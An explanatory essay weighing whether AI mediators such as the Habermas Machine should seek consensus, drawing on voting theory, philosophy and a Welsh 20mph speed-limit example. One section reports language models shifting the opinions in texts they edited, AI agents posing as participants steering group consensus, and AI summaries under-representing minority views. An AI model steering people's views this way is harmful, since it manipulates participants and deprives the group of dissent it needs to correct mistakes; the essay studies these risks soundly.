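# Should AI-Mediated Deliberation Aim for Consensus? Agreement, Manipulation and the Value of Reversible Decisions

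## What consensus and reversibility mean when citizens deliberate

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and information about a shared decision before making it. Political scientists and governments have organised such discussions among ordinary citizens for decades, often in a mini-public, a group that organisers choose by lot so that it resembles the population. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have also made possible an AI mediator, a program that takes in participants' written views and drafts a text meant to win their joint endorsement. Theorists disagree about whether such a program should aim for agreement. The question is hard partly because people use the word "consensus" for several quite different results.

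Suppose a council in Wales asks twenty residents about the speed limit on their town's main road, which fell from 30mph to 20mph in September 2023. Some want to keep 20mph because children cross the road on the way to school. Others want 30mph back because they drive the road every day or depend on a bus that now runs late. Each resident writes a paragraph, and an AI mediator drafts a group statement: the town wants safe crossings and punctual buses, and the limit should stay at 20mph near the school but return to 30mph beyond the last houses. Sixteen residents endorse the statement, and the council acts on it. What have the sixteen agreed on, and how could anyone undo the decision if it turns out to be a mistake?

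### Four results that people call consensus

In the strictest sense, consensus is unanimity on an option, meaning every resident would put the same speed limit first. Groups rarely reach it. In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, the philosopher Christian List (2002) explained why more discussion may not help. People can accept all the same facts about a new industrial development, including its environmental effects, and still disagree on whether those effects matter more than the expected economic benefits. The residents could likewise accept the same figures on injuries and bus delays but weigh them differently.

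Substantive agreement means agreement on which option is best. It is a matter of degree, with unanimity as its limit. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) describes a jury of twelve citizens who considered five options for the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. Substantive agreement had grown, although five jurors still dissented, and the group had moved to one end of the range of options instead of the middle.

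People may also back the same option for different reasons. Among the viewpoints Dryzek and Niemeyer found in the Bloomfield dispute, "Pragmatists" wanted the road open because they put the local community's needs first. "Optimists" put the environment first but also wanted it open, because they believed tourism would raise concern for the forest. An agreement like this depends partly on a prediction. If tourism damaged the forest, the Optimists would have a reason to change sides, but the Pragmatists would not.

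Meta-agreement is agreement on what the disagreement is about. In List's account, people reach it when they see the options as lying along one common dimension, even if they prefer different points on it. The residents might agree that their real question is how much journey time to give up for safety, with 20mph throughout at one end, 30mph throughout at the other and the split limit between them. Preferences then tend to form a pattern that voting theorists call "single-peaked". Dryzek and Niemeyer use the related term "meta-consensus" more broadly, to also cover accepting opponents' values as legitimate and their factual beliefs as credible. Neither version requires people to move closer on the decision itself, so the town could reach full meta-agreement and remain split ten against ten.

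The council has only residents' endorsement of a text, which shows less about their views than it seems to. A resident may sign because they think the split limit is the best option, because they prefer it to the 30mph limit that the council might otherwise have restored, or because the wording is vague enough to suit everyone. Dryzek and Niemeyer make this point about mediated disputes in general. Environmentalists, for example, may accept "responsible development" because they expect something worse without it, even though it is far from their first choice.

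People can also endorse a text that records their disagreement. In Colorado, between 60 and 70 people, among them gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, met over several months to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. Their written agreement stated that prevention methods had to suit a range of moral perspectives. It included moral education in schools, which the activists objected to, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians objected to. Each side signed without giving up its objection. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who develop AI mediators, count a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as common ground in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). To learn which kind of consensus the sixteen signatures represent, the council would have to ask the residents to rank the options privately as well.

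### Undoing a decision, and noticing that it needs undoing

Legal reversibility is how easily the rules allow someone to repeal or amend a decision. The residents' statement has no legal force, so reversing the decision would mean changing the order that the council based on it. The rules in Wales are fairly permissive. According to Welsh Government guidance, a national order cut the general limit to 20mph on "restricted" roads, broadly those with street lamps no more than 200 yards apart, but local highway authorities may still set 30mph on particular roads. The guidance advises against 30mph within 100 metres' walk of a school, though an authority can allow it if it gives clear reasons. The authority must make a traffic regulation order, which includes local consultation, according to the campaign briefing *The Restricted Roads Order Q and A*. The council could therefore reverse either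 half of its decision without a vote in the national parliament.

Political reversibility is different because it depends on whether those who lost have a realistic chance of assembling a later majority. That chance can shift, as the votes on Wales's national 20mph default speed limit show. The Senedd, the Welsh parliament, approved the default in July 2022 by 39 votes to 15. Labour, the party behind the policy, lost the election of May 2026, and another party, Reform, then proposed a motion to scrap the default. Groves (2026) reported in *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits* that members rejected the motion by 51 votes to 37. Opponents of the limit lost both times, but their share of the votes cast rose from 28 to 42 per cent. The same legal power of repeal would be worth much less to a minority with no prospect of finding allies, such as one street that the rest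 of the town always outvotes.

Even a decision that is easy to repeal will stand if nobody notices that it is wrong. A decision stays open to correction when the critics, counter-arguments and records of dissent that could reveal a mistake survive. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* (October 2026) gives figures that anyone can check. Collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads combined were 37 per cent lower in April to June 2026 than in the same quarter of 2023, before the default limit became 20mph. The figures favour the policy but do not show how much of the fall it caused. Collisions on all Welsh roads also fell by 19 per cent in the year to mid-2026, when the default stayed at 20mph throughout, so the lower limit is probably not the only cause. In the Senedd debate Reform's transport spokesman, Jason O'Connell, pointed to rising fatalities instead. Wales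 therefore has public figures to argue over and critics with a platform. In the imaginary town, openness to correction depends largely on the four residents who refused to sign. If the statement leaves out their reasons and accidents later rise on the outer stretch, the council will have no record that anyone predicted them.

Durability, meaning how long people keep the opinions they held at the end of deliberation, is separate from all of this. It can change while laws, coalitions and public records stay as they were. In *20mph and all that*, the Welsh Labour politician Alun Davies (2026) recalls that the 20mph pledge was relatively popular in 2021 and concedes that the limit is now widely disliked, but insists that it saves lives every day. Davies campaigned for the limit and is not a neutral witness, but support can fade while a policy works. Residents may also keep an opinion for ten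 years, either because the evidence keeps supporting it or because nobody has given them a reason to reconsider. If a follow-up survey finds the same answers a year later, researchers cannot tell which explanation is right unless they also ask what people know and which objections they have heard.

### Three ways of organising deliberation

A deliberative poll measures what a cross-section of the public thinks before and after informed discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues developed the method, and *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) sets out the steps. Organisers interview between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people about a policy issue, give them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend of group discussion, then ask everyone the same questions again. Some polls add a control group that does not deliberate. The interviews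 are confidential and nobody asks the participants to agree, so the result is two distributions of opinion, such as how many people supported a 20mph limit on Friday and how many did on Sunday. The method is expensive. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) lists trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payments to participants among its costs.

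A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and votes on joint recommendations. Enríquez and colleagues put the typical size at 50 to 200 people and mention electoral reform and climate policy among the subjects. Members usually hear from experts before discussing the issue among themselves, as they did in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began work in 2016. An assembly differs from a deliberative poll mainly in its final vote. Members have to settle on wording and then accept or reject it, and a government or parliament receives a proposal instead of survey results. A recommendation may pass by a narrow majority, so the fact that it passed does not show how far the members agreed.

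With an AI mediator, participants need never meet. Each writes an opinion, and a language model generates several candidate statements meant to combine these opinions. In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues describe, a second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and the program selects a winner by treating those predictions as votes. Participants critique the winning statement, the program produces revised versions, and participants choose among them. Tessler and colleagues stress that the output is a nonbinding proposal that people remain free to reject.

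*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes a mediator that its developers trained to maximise approval within groups of three to five people, not to promote any particular view. Maximising approval is still a choice, and critics dispute it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an objection from a scholar named Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, even Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom DeepMind named its system, did not hold that discussion should be structured to end in consensus.

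### Who could manipulate the result

Participants can manipulate a result by misreporting their views. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, say that a person has an opportunity to manipulate when the group's answer would differ from their own if they reported honestly, and some dishonest report would move the group's answer in their direction. Suppose five residents judge the right speed limit to be 20, 20, 25, 30 and 30mph, and the council takes the average, which is 25. If one of the residents who thinks 30 is right claims to think 50 is, the average rises to 29. If the council instead takes the median, the middle value when the five are put in order, the same false report leaves the result at 25. How much people can manipulate a result therefore depends on the rule for combining their views. That rule is harder to inspect with an AI mediator. Tessler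 and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input and that some people might learn to exploit it through repeated use.

Whoever sets the agenda can also influence the outcome, even if every participant is honest. A council officer might offer only a choice between 20mph and 30mph throughout, so that the split limit never comes to a vote. The officer might invite a bus company to give evidence but not the school. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, the order of the votes alone can decide the winner.

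The third opportunity belongs to whoever builds or attacks the tool. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports tests in which language models from several developers edited people's texts on contested topics and shifted them in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. It also reports an audit of a feature on the social network X that explains posts to readers, which found a pro-life slant in the feature's output on abortion and traced it to specific design choices. An unintended slant is an error, not manipulation, but it shows what a developer could do deliberately. Outsiders might also pose as participants. In the experiment behind *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents with no official role as mediators influenced which convention a group settled on. To an observer, the resulting consensus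 may look like one that people reached unaided. The task was naming abstract images, where nobody has much at stake, so it is weak evidence about a quarrel over a road.

### Two rival claims

Those who favour agreement can claim that it protects a decision from manipulation. According to List's 2017 review, if discussion leads people to see their options along one common dimension, and their preferences line up accordingly, nobody gains by voting insincerely under majority voting. This protection comes from meta-agreement, which is agreement about the dimension rather than the decision, so even an evenly divided group could have it. Merely endorsing the same text may not provide it. It also protects much better against participants who misreport their preferences than against a biased drafter. The authority of sixteen signatures may even make a statement a more attractive target for tampering.

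The rival claim is that agreement makes errors harder to correct. A large group of independent people, each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, will usually reach a correct majority judgement because their mistakes cancel out. List notes that discussion can make each person better informed but also make their judgements less independent, so that they come to share mistakes. Discussion sometimes leaves groups more extreme than they began, though researchers have seen this mostly in like-minded groups and less in mixed ones. AI may add other pressures. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that when several AI agents visibly agreed, people could change their minds quickly and with less deliberation, whereas a dissenting agent could slow them down. Enríquez and colleagues warn that summaries by language models often under-represent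 minority views, and a group would need those views to find its mistake.

Both claims could be true, for related reasons. A stable majority winner is harder for a manipulator to overturn, but it may also leave the losers with less to hope for. List cites an argument by the political scientist Nicholas Miller that unstable majorities need not be bad for democracy. To test the first claim, researchers could check whether dishonest or hostile input changes the result less in groups that have reached agreement than in groups that have not. To test the second, they could check whether groups under pressure to agree take longer to abandon a wrong answer than groups that keep a record of their disagreement.

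## What voting theory says about manipulation and permanent losers

The claim that agreement protects a decision from manipulation comes from voting theory, and so does a well-known reply to it. An example with three options and three groups of voters is enough to explain both arguments.

Suppose the Welsh council consults 21 residents about the main road, seven from each of three groups. Option x is 20mph throughout, y is the split limit and z is 30mph throughout. Parents want traffic as slow as possible, so they rank the options x, y, z. Bus users like the split limit best but prefer 30mph throughout to 20mph throughout, so they rank them y, z, x. Drivers want 30mph throughout and rank the options z, x, y, putting the split limit last because they think a limit that changes halfway will confuse people.

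### A majority that goes round in circles

Parents and drivers prefer x to y, so x beats y by 14 votes to 7. Parents and bus users prefer y to z, so y beats z by the same margin. Bus users and drivers prefer z to x, so z beats x, again by 14 to 7. This is called a majority cycle, because the majority preferences form a loop even though each resident ranks the options consistently. Whichever option the council adopts, two thirds of the residents would prefer the same alternative.

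The council might try to settle the matter with two votes, one between a pair of options and another between the winner and the option left over. In that case whoever sets the order can choose the result:

| First vote | Goes through | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y against z | y | y against x | x |
| x against z | z | z against y | y |
| x against y | x | x against z | z |

If people vote honestly, the option that enters last always wins. Residents who look ahead can defeat a particular plan. In the third row, honest voting leaves the parents with z, their last choice. If they vote for y in the first round, although they prefer x, y wins that round and then beats z. But the council officer who draws up the timetable can still control the result. If all three groups look ahead, the three rows produce z, x and y instead of x, y and z, so an officer who expects this can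 pick a different row.

The officer's power grows when options differ in more than one respect. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other, except under very special conditions. If the residents were voting on both the speed limit and the sum spent on crossings, the officer could start from a popular package and lead them, through a series of majority votes, to one that hardly anybody would have chosen at the outset.

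Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. List cites several studies that found that cycles are rare in real votes. Even if three people each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations would form a cycle. The chance rises with more people and more options, but in a large electorate it usually shrinks towards zero once some rankings are even slightly more common than others. A cycle over three speed limits is therefore unlikely. McKelvey's theorem is about options that can vary continuously in several ways at once, which is closer to bargaining over a budget or a long text.

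### Why no voting rule is safe from false reports

Even if the council replaced two-way votes with another way of counting the rankings, a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 would still apply. As stated in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025), the theorem covers any rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more options and under which each option wins for some combination of rankings. Under any such rule, either one particular person's favourite always wins, or somebody can, in at least one situation, get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

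The cycle gives an intuition for why. Suppose each group acts as a single voter and the rule resolves the cycle by choosing x. The bus users, who like x least, could pretend that z is their favourite. Fourteen of the 21 ballots would then put z first, and a rule that respects majorities would have to choose it, giving the bus users their second choice instead of their last. If the rule had chosen y, the drivers could have done the same by claiming to want x, and if it had chosen z, the parents could have claimed to want y. A rule could stop the bus users from gaining this way only by still choosing x when two thirds of the ballots put z first, and then the parents would seem to be deciding everything.

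The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation exist, but people may be too honest to use them or may know too little about one another's rankings to see them. No better method of counting votes will remove these opportunities entirely as long as people may rank the options in any order. Deliberation might help by changing which rankings people hold.

### What happens when the drivers change their second choice

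Suppose the residents talk and the drivers come to accept that clear signs would deal with the confusion. They still want 30mph but now rank the split limit second, giving the order z, y, x. Nobody's favourite has changed, so first choices still divide seven, seven and seven. But y now beats both other options by 14 to 7. Bus users and drivers prefer it to x, and parents and bus users prefer it to z. That makes y a Condorcet winner, an option that no other option beats. If people vote honestly, y wins in every row of the table.

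The three rankings are now single-peaked on the line x, y, z, meaning that each group has a favourite and likes the options less the further they lie from it. The drivers' old ranking didn't fit this pattern because it fell from z to y and then rose again at x. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed why the pattern guarantees a winner. If the 21 residents line up in order of their favourites, the middle person is the eleventh, whose favourite is y. Everyone whose favourite is y or lies to its right prefers y to any option on its left, and they are more than half the group. The same reasoning works for options on the right, so no option can beat the median favourite.

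The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median also removes the reason to misreport. Suppose the council asks each resident only for a favourite and adopts the median answer. A parent who wants x is already to the left of the median, so exaggerating achieves nothing. Parents could shift the result only by claiming to want z, and if four of them did so, it would move from y to z, which they like least. Bus users already have what they want, and the same reasoning applies to drivers in the opposite direction. The argument also covers rules in which the organisers add some fixed ballots beforehand, for instance to favour the existing limit. But it depends on single-peaked preferences. Under the drivers' old ranking, four of them could have claimed to want x and moved the result from y, then their last choice, to x, their second.

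List describes majority rule as safe from strategic voting when people's preferences are single-peaked, but this holds only if the ballots they cast are single-peaked too. A short proof that Sahrani reproduces shows why the ballots matter. Suppose y is the Condorcet winner and a resident prefers z. That resident is not part of the majority that prefers y to z, so a false ballot from them cannot break up that majority and make z the Condorcet winner. It can, however, leave the group with no Condorcet winner.

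The drivers could exploit this even after the discussion. If the council first puts x against y, they can vote for x, now their last choice, to eliminate y. Then z beats x by 14 to 7 and the drivers get their favourite. They would have cast the same votes honestly before the discussion, so nobody could prove bad faith. The parents could stop them by voting for y in the first round, but only if they anticipated the plan. The council could prevent this tactic by having voters name only their favourites and choosing the median, because voters would not rank the other options.

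Single-peaked preferences don't require unanimity. John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion can produce them in three steps, which List restates in his review. People first identify a common issue, such as the trade-off between safety and journey time. They then agree on the order of the options along it, with the split limit in the middle. Finally, each person picks a favourite point and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

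List points to a weaker condition, due to the economist Amartya Sen, that also rules out cycles. One way to meet it is for every set of three options to contain one that nobody ranks last. After the discussion, nobody ranks the split limit last. The cycle would disappear even if only four of the seven drivers changed their ranking, because y would then beat x by 11 votes to 10.

### Does a stable winner create permanent losers?

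Nicholas Miller thought it was a mistake to try to get rid of cycles. Pluralist theorists of democracy had long held that some patterns of disagreement help a political system survive, particularly divisions that cut across one another, so that opponents on one issue are allies on the next. In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller (1983) observed that voting theorists blame essentially the same patterns for unstable majorities. The instability may itself help the system last, because the majority that won can later break up, which gives the losers a reason to keep taking part.

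The original example fits this description. Each group wins two of the three contests and loses one, and no loss is final. If the council adopts 20mph throughout, bus users and drivers can replace it with 30mph. Parents and bus users can then replace that with the split limit, and parents and drivers can replace the split limit with 20mph.

Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, gave a firmer argument for the connection between cycles and losers. A permanent loser is someone on the losing side of every two-way vote. Given any two options, the majority prefers the one this person ranks lower, so the majority's ranking is this person's ranking reversed. One person's ranking contains no cycle, and reversing it cannot create one, so a group with a cycle cannot have a permanent loser.

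The converse fails, as the residents' revised rankings show. The majority now ranks the options y, z, x. A permanent loser would have to rank them x, z, y, and nobody does. The parents lose when x is compared with y or z, but win when y is compared with z. The drivers lose only when z is compared with y. The bus users share the majority's ranking, so they now win every time.

Miller proves that with three options and no cycle, at least one voter is on the winning side of every pairwise vote. One majority prefers the top option to the middle one, and another prefers the middle option to the bottom one. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that member has the same ranking as the majority. With four options, there may be no such voter. In one of Miller's examples, three voters have different favourites but all rank a fourth option second. That option beats each of the others, so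 every voter is on the losing side when it is paired with their favourite.

Miller also shows that single-peaked preferences can produce permanent losers only if the median person's favourite is at one end of the line. If 11 of the 21 residents wanted 20mph throughout, they would win every vote, and anyone who ranked the options z, y, x would lose every vote. Permanent losers therefore come from lopsided divisions, such as one between a single street and the rest of the town. Agreeing on what the dispute is about does not by itself create permanent losers, but it does not prevent them either.

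Still, losing every possible contest is a very strict test of who counts as a loser. After the discussion, parents and drivers both live with their second choice, and neither group can win a majority for its first choice as long as the options and rankings stay the same. During the cycle, either group could. The town has therefore given up some political reversibility, even though it has no permanent losers in Miller's sense.

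The lost chance to reverse the decision was worth less than it sounds. One majority could bring back 20mph, but the next could replace it with 30mph, and the officer who drew up the timetable might gain more from the confusion than any of the three groups. The reversals would also have nothing to do with whether the road had become more dangerous.

Miller's case is stronger for a series of decisions than for a single one. Suppose a town decides two questions and 60 per cent of people are on the winning side each time. If the same people win both, 40 per cent lose twice. If views on one question are unrelated to views on the other, only 16 per cent do. The average person wins 60 per cent of the time in both cases, but defeats are spread more evenly in the second. After ten unrelated questions of this kind, only about one person in 10,000 would have lost every time. This benefit depends on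 having several questions that divide people along different lines, and it can occur without a cycle.

Cycles appear when people can give way on one question to win on another. Suppose the council also has to decide whether to keep a car park or turn it into a playground, and the 21 residents fall into three new groups of seven. The first group wants 20mph and the car park. The second wants 30mph and the car park, but cares more about the speed limit. The third wants 20mph and the playground, but cares more about the playground. Fourteen residents support 20mph and 14 support the car park. Yet the second and third groups, also 14 residents, would both prefer 30mph with a playground to 20mph with the car park, because each would win on the question it cares about more.

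Such a "coalition of minorities" can overturn a decision that looked secure. Miller shows that, with two questions, it can succeed only if most people who are in the minority on just one question care more about that question than about the other. He also grants that spreading defeats evenly may not stabilize a democracy unless people win reasonably often. A council could therefore seek a common position on each question separately and still leave the losers some hope, as long as the same people did not lose every time.

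### How much agreement a shared line requires

Dryzek and List present meta-agreement as a modest goal that leaves room for pluralism. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that it is neither modest nor friendly to pluralism. To place the speed limits on a line from "safe" to "fast", the residents must agree that these are the two values that matter and that they conflict. They must also agree on what "safe" means and what each limit would do. Much political disagreement is about these things. For example, a libertarian, a conservative and a feminist may all defend "gender equality" but mean different policies by it.

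On this view, agreeing on a decision can be easier than agreeing on what it is about. Ottonelli and Porello note that different strands of feminist and liberal thought have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while holding quite different ideas of an equal society. They add that arranging views along a single line turns people who merely differ into opponents, because it leaves room only for two poles and a compromise between them.

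Their most serious objection concerns dissenters. The three-step account treats people as irrational if they have accepted the common issue and the order of the options but their ranking still does not fit the line. Ottonelli and Porello reply that nobody can tell whether people have accepted the same line until they have ranked the options. For example, a driver might agree that the question is safety against journey time but still rank the split limit last. That need not be irrational, because the driver may believe that people will miss the sign and speed past the school, which would make the split limit less safe than it looks. If the others press the driver to change the ranking, the town gets a stable winner by discarding a warning about the option it is about to adopt.

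The objection applies to one way of reaching single-peaked preferences, but the theorems of Black and Moulin hold however those preferences arise. Ottonelli and Porello themselves say that discussion might produce them without meta-agreement. For example, parents may put up with the split limit because it protects the school, and drivers because it frees the rest of the road. But as in the Bloomfield dispute, new evidence could then change one group's view and not the other's.

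William Riker, the political scientist who did most to publicise the case against majority rule, accepted that majority voting would produce coherent results if voters shared a common dimension. According to List, he expected this only on minor issues.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to ask when discussion brings order to a group's preferences. Sahrani sets out the model step by step. Each simulated person has a ranking and a bias, b, between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly they favour their own view. People announce their rankings one after another in random order. After each announcement every listener adopts whichever ranking minimises

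b × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from the ranking just heard)².

One simple measure of distance is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in a different order. For example, a driver might rank the options z, x, y and hear a bus user announce y, z, x. These rankings differ on two pairs. If b is the driver's bias, the penalty is 4(1 − b) for keeping the original ranking, 4b for adopting the bus user's, and 1 for z, y, x, which lies halfway between them. A driver whose bias is between a quarter and three quarters therefore moves to z, y, x, the change that ended the cycle, while a driver with a stronger bias does not move.

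Rafiee Rad and Roy found that discussion tends to bring groups closer to "single-plateaued" preferences, which are like single-peaked preferences but allow people to be indifferent between their top options. When people are strongly biased towards their own opinions, however, discussion tends to create incoherent majorities instead of removing them. Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 voters and three options. No cycles survived at biases below 0.73. Between 0.73 and 0.85, on one of three measures of distance, even groups that started without a cycle could finish with one, and exactly three rankings remained. A likely reason is that people this stubborn respond only to a ranking directly opposite to their own, and no two of the three rankings in a cycle are direct opposites, so nobody changes their ranking once the group reaches those three.

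Both of Rafiee Rad and Roy's results hold whether or not the simulated people reach meta-agreement. As Sahrani points out, the people in this model don't know what the decision is about. They exchange rankings without giving reasons, and their rankings move closer together. Rankings can therefore become more orderly simply because people are willing to give way, so greater order doesn't prove that anyone understands the issue better. Data from real groups are a little more encouraging for Dryzek and List. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* that preferences became more single-peaked after deliberative polls, although substantive agreement did not generally increase.

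### Steering the discussion and learning from the result

Moulin's guarantee covers the final ballot but not the discussion that made people's preferences single-peaked. Sahrani shows why by treating the discussion and vote together as one voting rule that takes the rankings people arrive with and produces a winner. If the discussion works in a fixed way, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to the whole process, so somebody will sometimes gain by misrepresenting their views during the discussion. The same would be true of an AI mediator that follows fixed steps to predict participants' rankings and tally them.

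One way to manipulate deliberation is to exaggerate. In Rafiee Rad and Roy's model, suppose a stubborn parent ranks the options x, y, z and a neighbour with a bias of one half ranks them y, x, z. If the parent is honest, the neighbour has no more reason to move than to stay. If the parent pretends to detest y, the split limit, and announces x, z, y, the neighbour moves halfway, to x, y, z, which is the parent's true ranking.

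A chair who sets the speaking order can also influence the outcome without lying. In *Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation*, Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy simulated groups of fully rational participants and found that early speakers affected the outcome more than later ones. In the study's preprint, speaking early mattered more on average than the other factors compared, which included a speaker's social influence and the popularity of the speaker's opinion. The effect often accompanied a rise in single-plateaued preferences, so a group's preferences can look well ordered partly because of who spoke first.

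Choosing the line itself gives the most power. The residents moved to the split limit (y) because they came to see the question as safety against journey time, which put y in the middle. Starting from the original cycle, before anyone changed their mind, a council officer could instead have persuaded them that the real question was cost. The 20mph limit is already in force and costs nothing, 30mph throughout (z) needs a legal order and new signs, and the split limit needs all that and a marked boundary, so z is in the middle of this line. Parents who accepted this view would still put 20mph first but would put 30mph second, and z would then beat both rivals by 14 votes to 7. A third line, with 20mph (x) in the middle, would lead the bus users to put x second and make it the winner.

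In all three cases everyone's favourite stays the same, preferences end up single-peaked and the winner does not depend on the order of the votes. The officer who could once choose the result by ordering the votes can now choose it by framing the question, which is much harder to spot. If someone later adds a dimension, by persuading the residents to consider the crossings budget along with the speed limit, McKelvey's theorem applies again and another option may be able to beat the settled winner. The residents who won would probably call that manipulation, but it may be the only way for those who lost to reopen the decision.

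The theorems also treat rankings as fixed once the discussion ends, so they don't account for what people learn later. Residents prefer the split limit to 20mph throughout by 14 to 7, so the result could be reversed if four of the 14 changed their minds. Whether they would do so after a run of accidents depends on what they hear and who they hear it from. The drivers are the people most likely to recognise trouble with the split limit, since they predicted it before dropping the objection. But the theorems only consider the drivers' final ranking, which doesn't record that objection.

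## Philosophical arguments for seeking agreement and for keeping decisions open

Philosophers disagree about whether it is progress when the drivers in the Welsh town drop their objection to the split limit. Some hold that citizens should give way to a reason they cannot answer, as the drivers did. Others hold that the town has lost something it may need later.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

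A speed limit is coercive because the police can fine a driver who never agreed to it. Habermas and the American philosopher Joshua Cohen both hold that people who impose a rule on others owe them reasons, and that having more votes is not reason enough. For Cohen, a decision is legitimate only if it "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals" (quoted in Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer, *The consensus paradox*, 2014).

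The council's reasons must be ones that each resident could accept in a discussion free of threats and bribes, even if some residents actually disagree. If the council chose the split limit as a favour to the owner of the bus company, it would fail this test even with 21 signatures. A limit that passed by 11 votes to 10 because it protects children might meet it. Cohen accepted that discussion will often have to end in a majority vote, because even ideal conditions do not guarantee that people will find reasons they all accept.

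Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer set out the usual argument for trying to reach agreement, rather than only requiring that it be possible. People who deliberate must justify their positions to one another, which means trying to persuade everyone, and persuading everyone would produce a consensus. They must also give up their own position when they cannot answer a better argument. So anyone who argues in good faith is already aiming at agreement, however unlikely it is. The political scientist Michael Neblo adds that people with no hope of persuading one another would only be airing their prejudices, and might as well vote straight away.

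This supports less than it seems to, because persuading opponents is different from finding wording they can tolerate, and the Habermas Machine does only the latter. When a parent argues for 20mph throughout and the drivers argue for 30mph, each side wants the other to accept its limit and isn't looking for a statement both could sign.

Agreement may also help people act together. According to *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025), the machine's designers call agreement a prerequisite for collective action. Taken literally, that is wrong, because councils often act on narrow majorities. Valeria Ottonelli, who co-wrote the critique of meta-agreement, considers a better version of the argument, summarised in *Deliberation after Consensus* (Friberg-Fernros, Karlsson Schaffer and Holst, 2019). If citizens are to govern themselves, they should intend what they jointly decide.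 A group caught in a majority cycle does not intend any of the options, and consensus would seem to solve that problem. Ottonelli disagrees, because in deliberative theory consensus emerges from people following the arguments, so nobody intended that outcome either. She would rather have citizens judge case by case whether to follow the best argument wherever it leads or to vote tactically for the sake of stability.

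According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas calls consensus unattainable as a goal in a 2022 article, although critics often portray him as wanting every discussion to end in unanimity. Habermas asks only that participants be open to reaching agreement, because people who are set on imposing their position are manoeuvring rather than arguing. The outcome is presumed to be rational but stays open to challenge. Habermas had earlier described a majority vote as a pause in a continuing argument, which the minority might still win. He therefore already agrees with those who want to keep decisions open that decisions can be wrong.

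Theorists still disagree about whether people can aim at agreement without pressuring those who hold out. The political theorist Katarzyna Jezierska thinks that Habermas's theory relies on two conflicting elements: inclusive discussion, which brings in dissent, and consensus, which suppresses it. Jezierska would treat consensus as one possible outcome, ranking no higher than continued disagreement.

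This dispute is easier to settle with a distinction that Estlund and Landemore (2018) use in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*. Consensus can be the goal people pursue, the rule for when they may stop, or an outcome that happens to follow. In the film *12 Angry Men*, which they discuss as a depiction of good reasoning, eleven jurors first vote to convict. Because the jury may not stop until it is unanimous, the eleven have to hear out the twelfth, and they eventually acquit. If the jurors had made agreement their goal, the quickest way to reach it would have been for the twelfth to give in. A unanimity rule has the drawback of giving every participant a veto, but it protects a stubborn dissenter whom a shared desire to agree would put under pressure.

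### Provisional decisions and lasting conflicts

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, American political theorists, regard every democratic decision as provisional. It binds people for now, but they must be able to challenge it later. One reason is that people's understanding is imperfect, so some decisions will turn out to be mistakes. Another is that most decisions leave somebody on the losing side, who will accept defeat more readily if there is a real chance of reversing it, much as Miller argued about unstable majorities. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer also cite them for the point that newcomers and people who were children when a decision was made must live under rules they had no part in making.

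Provisional decisions have drawbacks. A bus company cannot redesign its timetable around a limit that may change every spring, and a right to reopen questions most benefits people with the time and money to keep using it. Gutmann and Thompson's principle does not specify how often a council should reconsider a decision, or at whose request.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a different reason to be cautious about agreement. As Wichers (2026) recounts in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Berlin held that liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, can conflict in ways that listening cannot resolve. Politics can at best maintain an "uneasy equilibrium" between them. Wichers concludes that democracy's merit is to institutionalise losing. Courts, second chambers and the rights of the opposition let the defeated side keep its standing and try again.

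Berlin's reason applies even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the council rightly puts safety ahead of journey times. The passengers who miss their connections still lose something that mattered, and no collision figures could prove them wrong to value it. They may want to reopen the question because their losses have added up. Berlin's view does not rule out seeking agreement, since people can accept that two values conflict and still settle on the same trade-off. It is a stronger argument against presenting that trade-off as one in which nobody loses anything.

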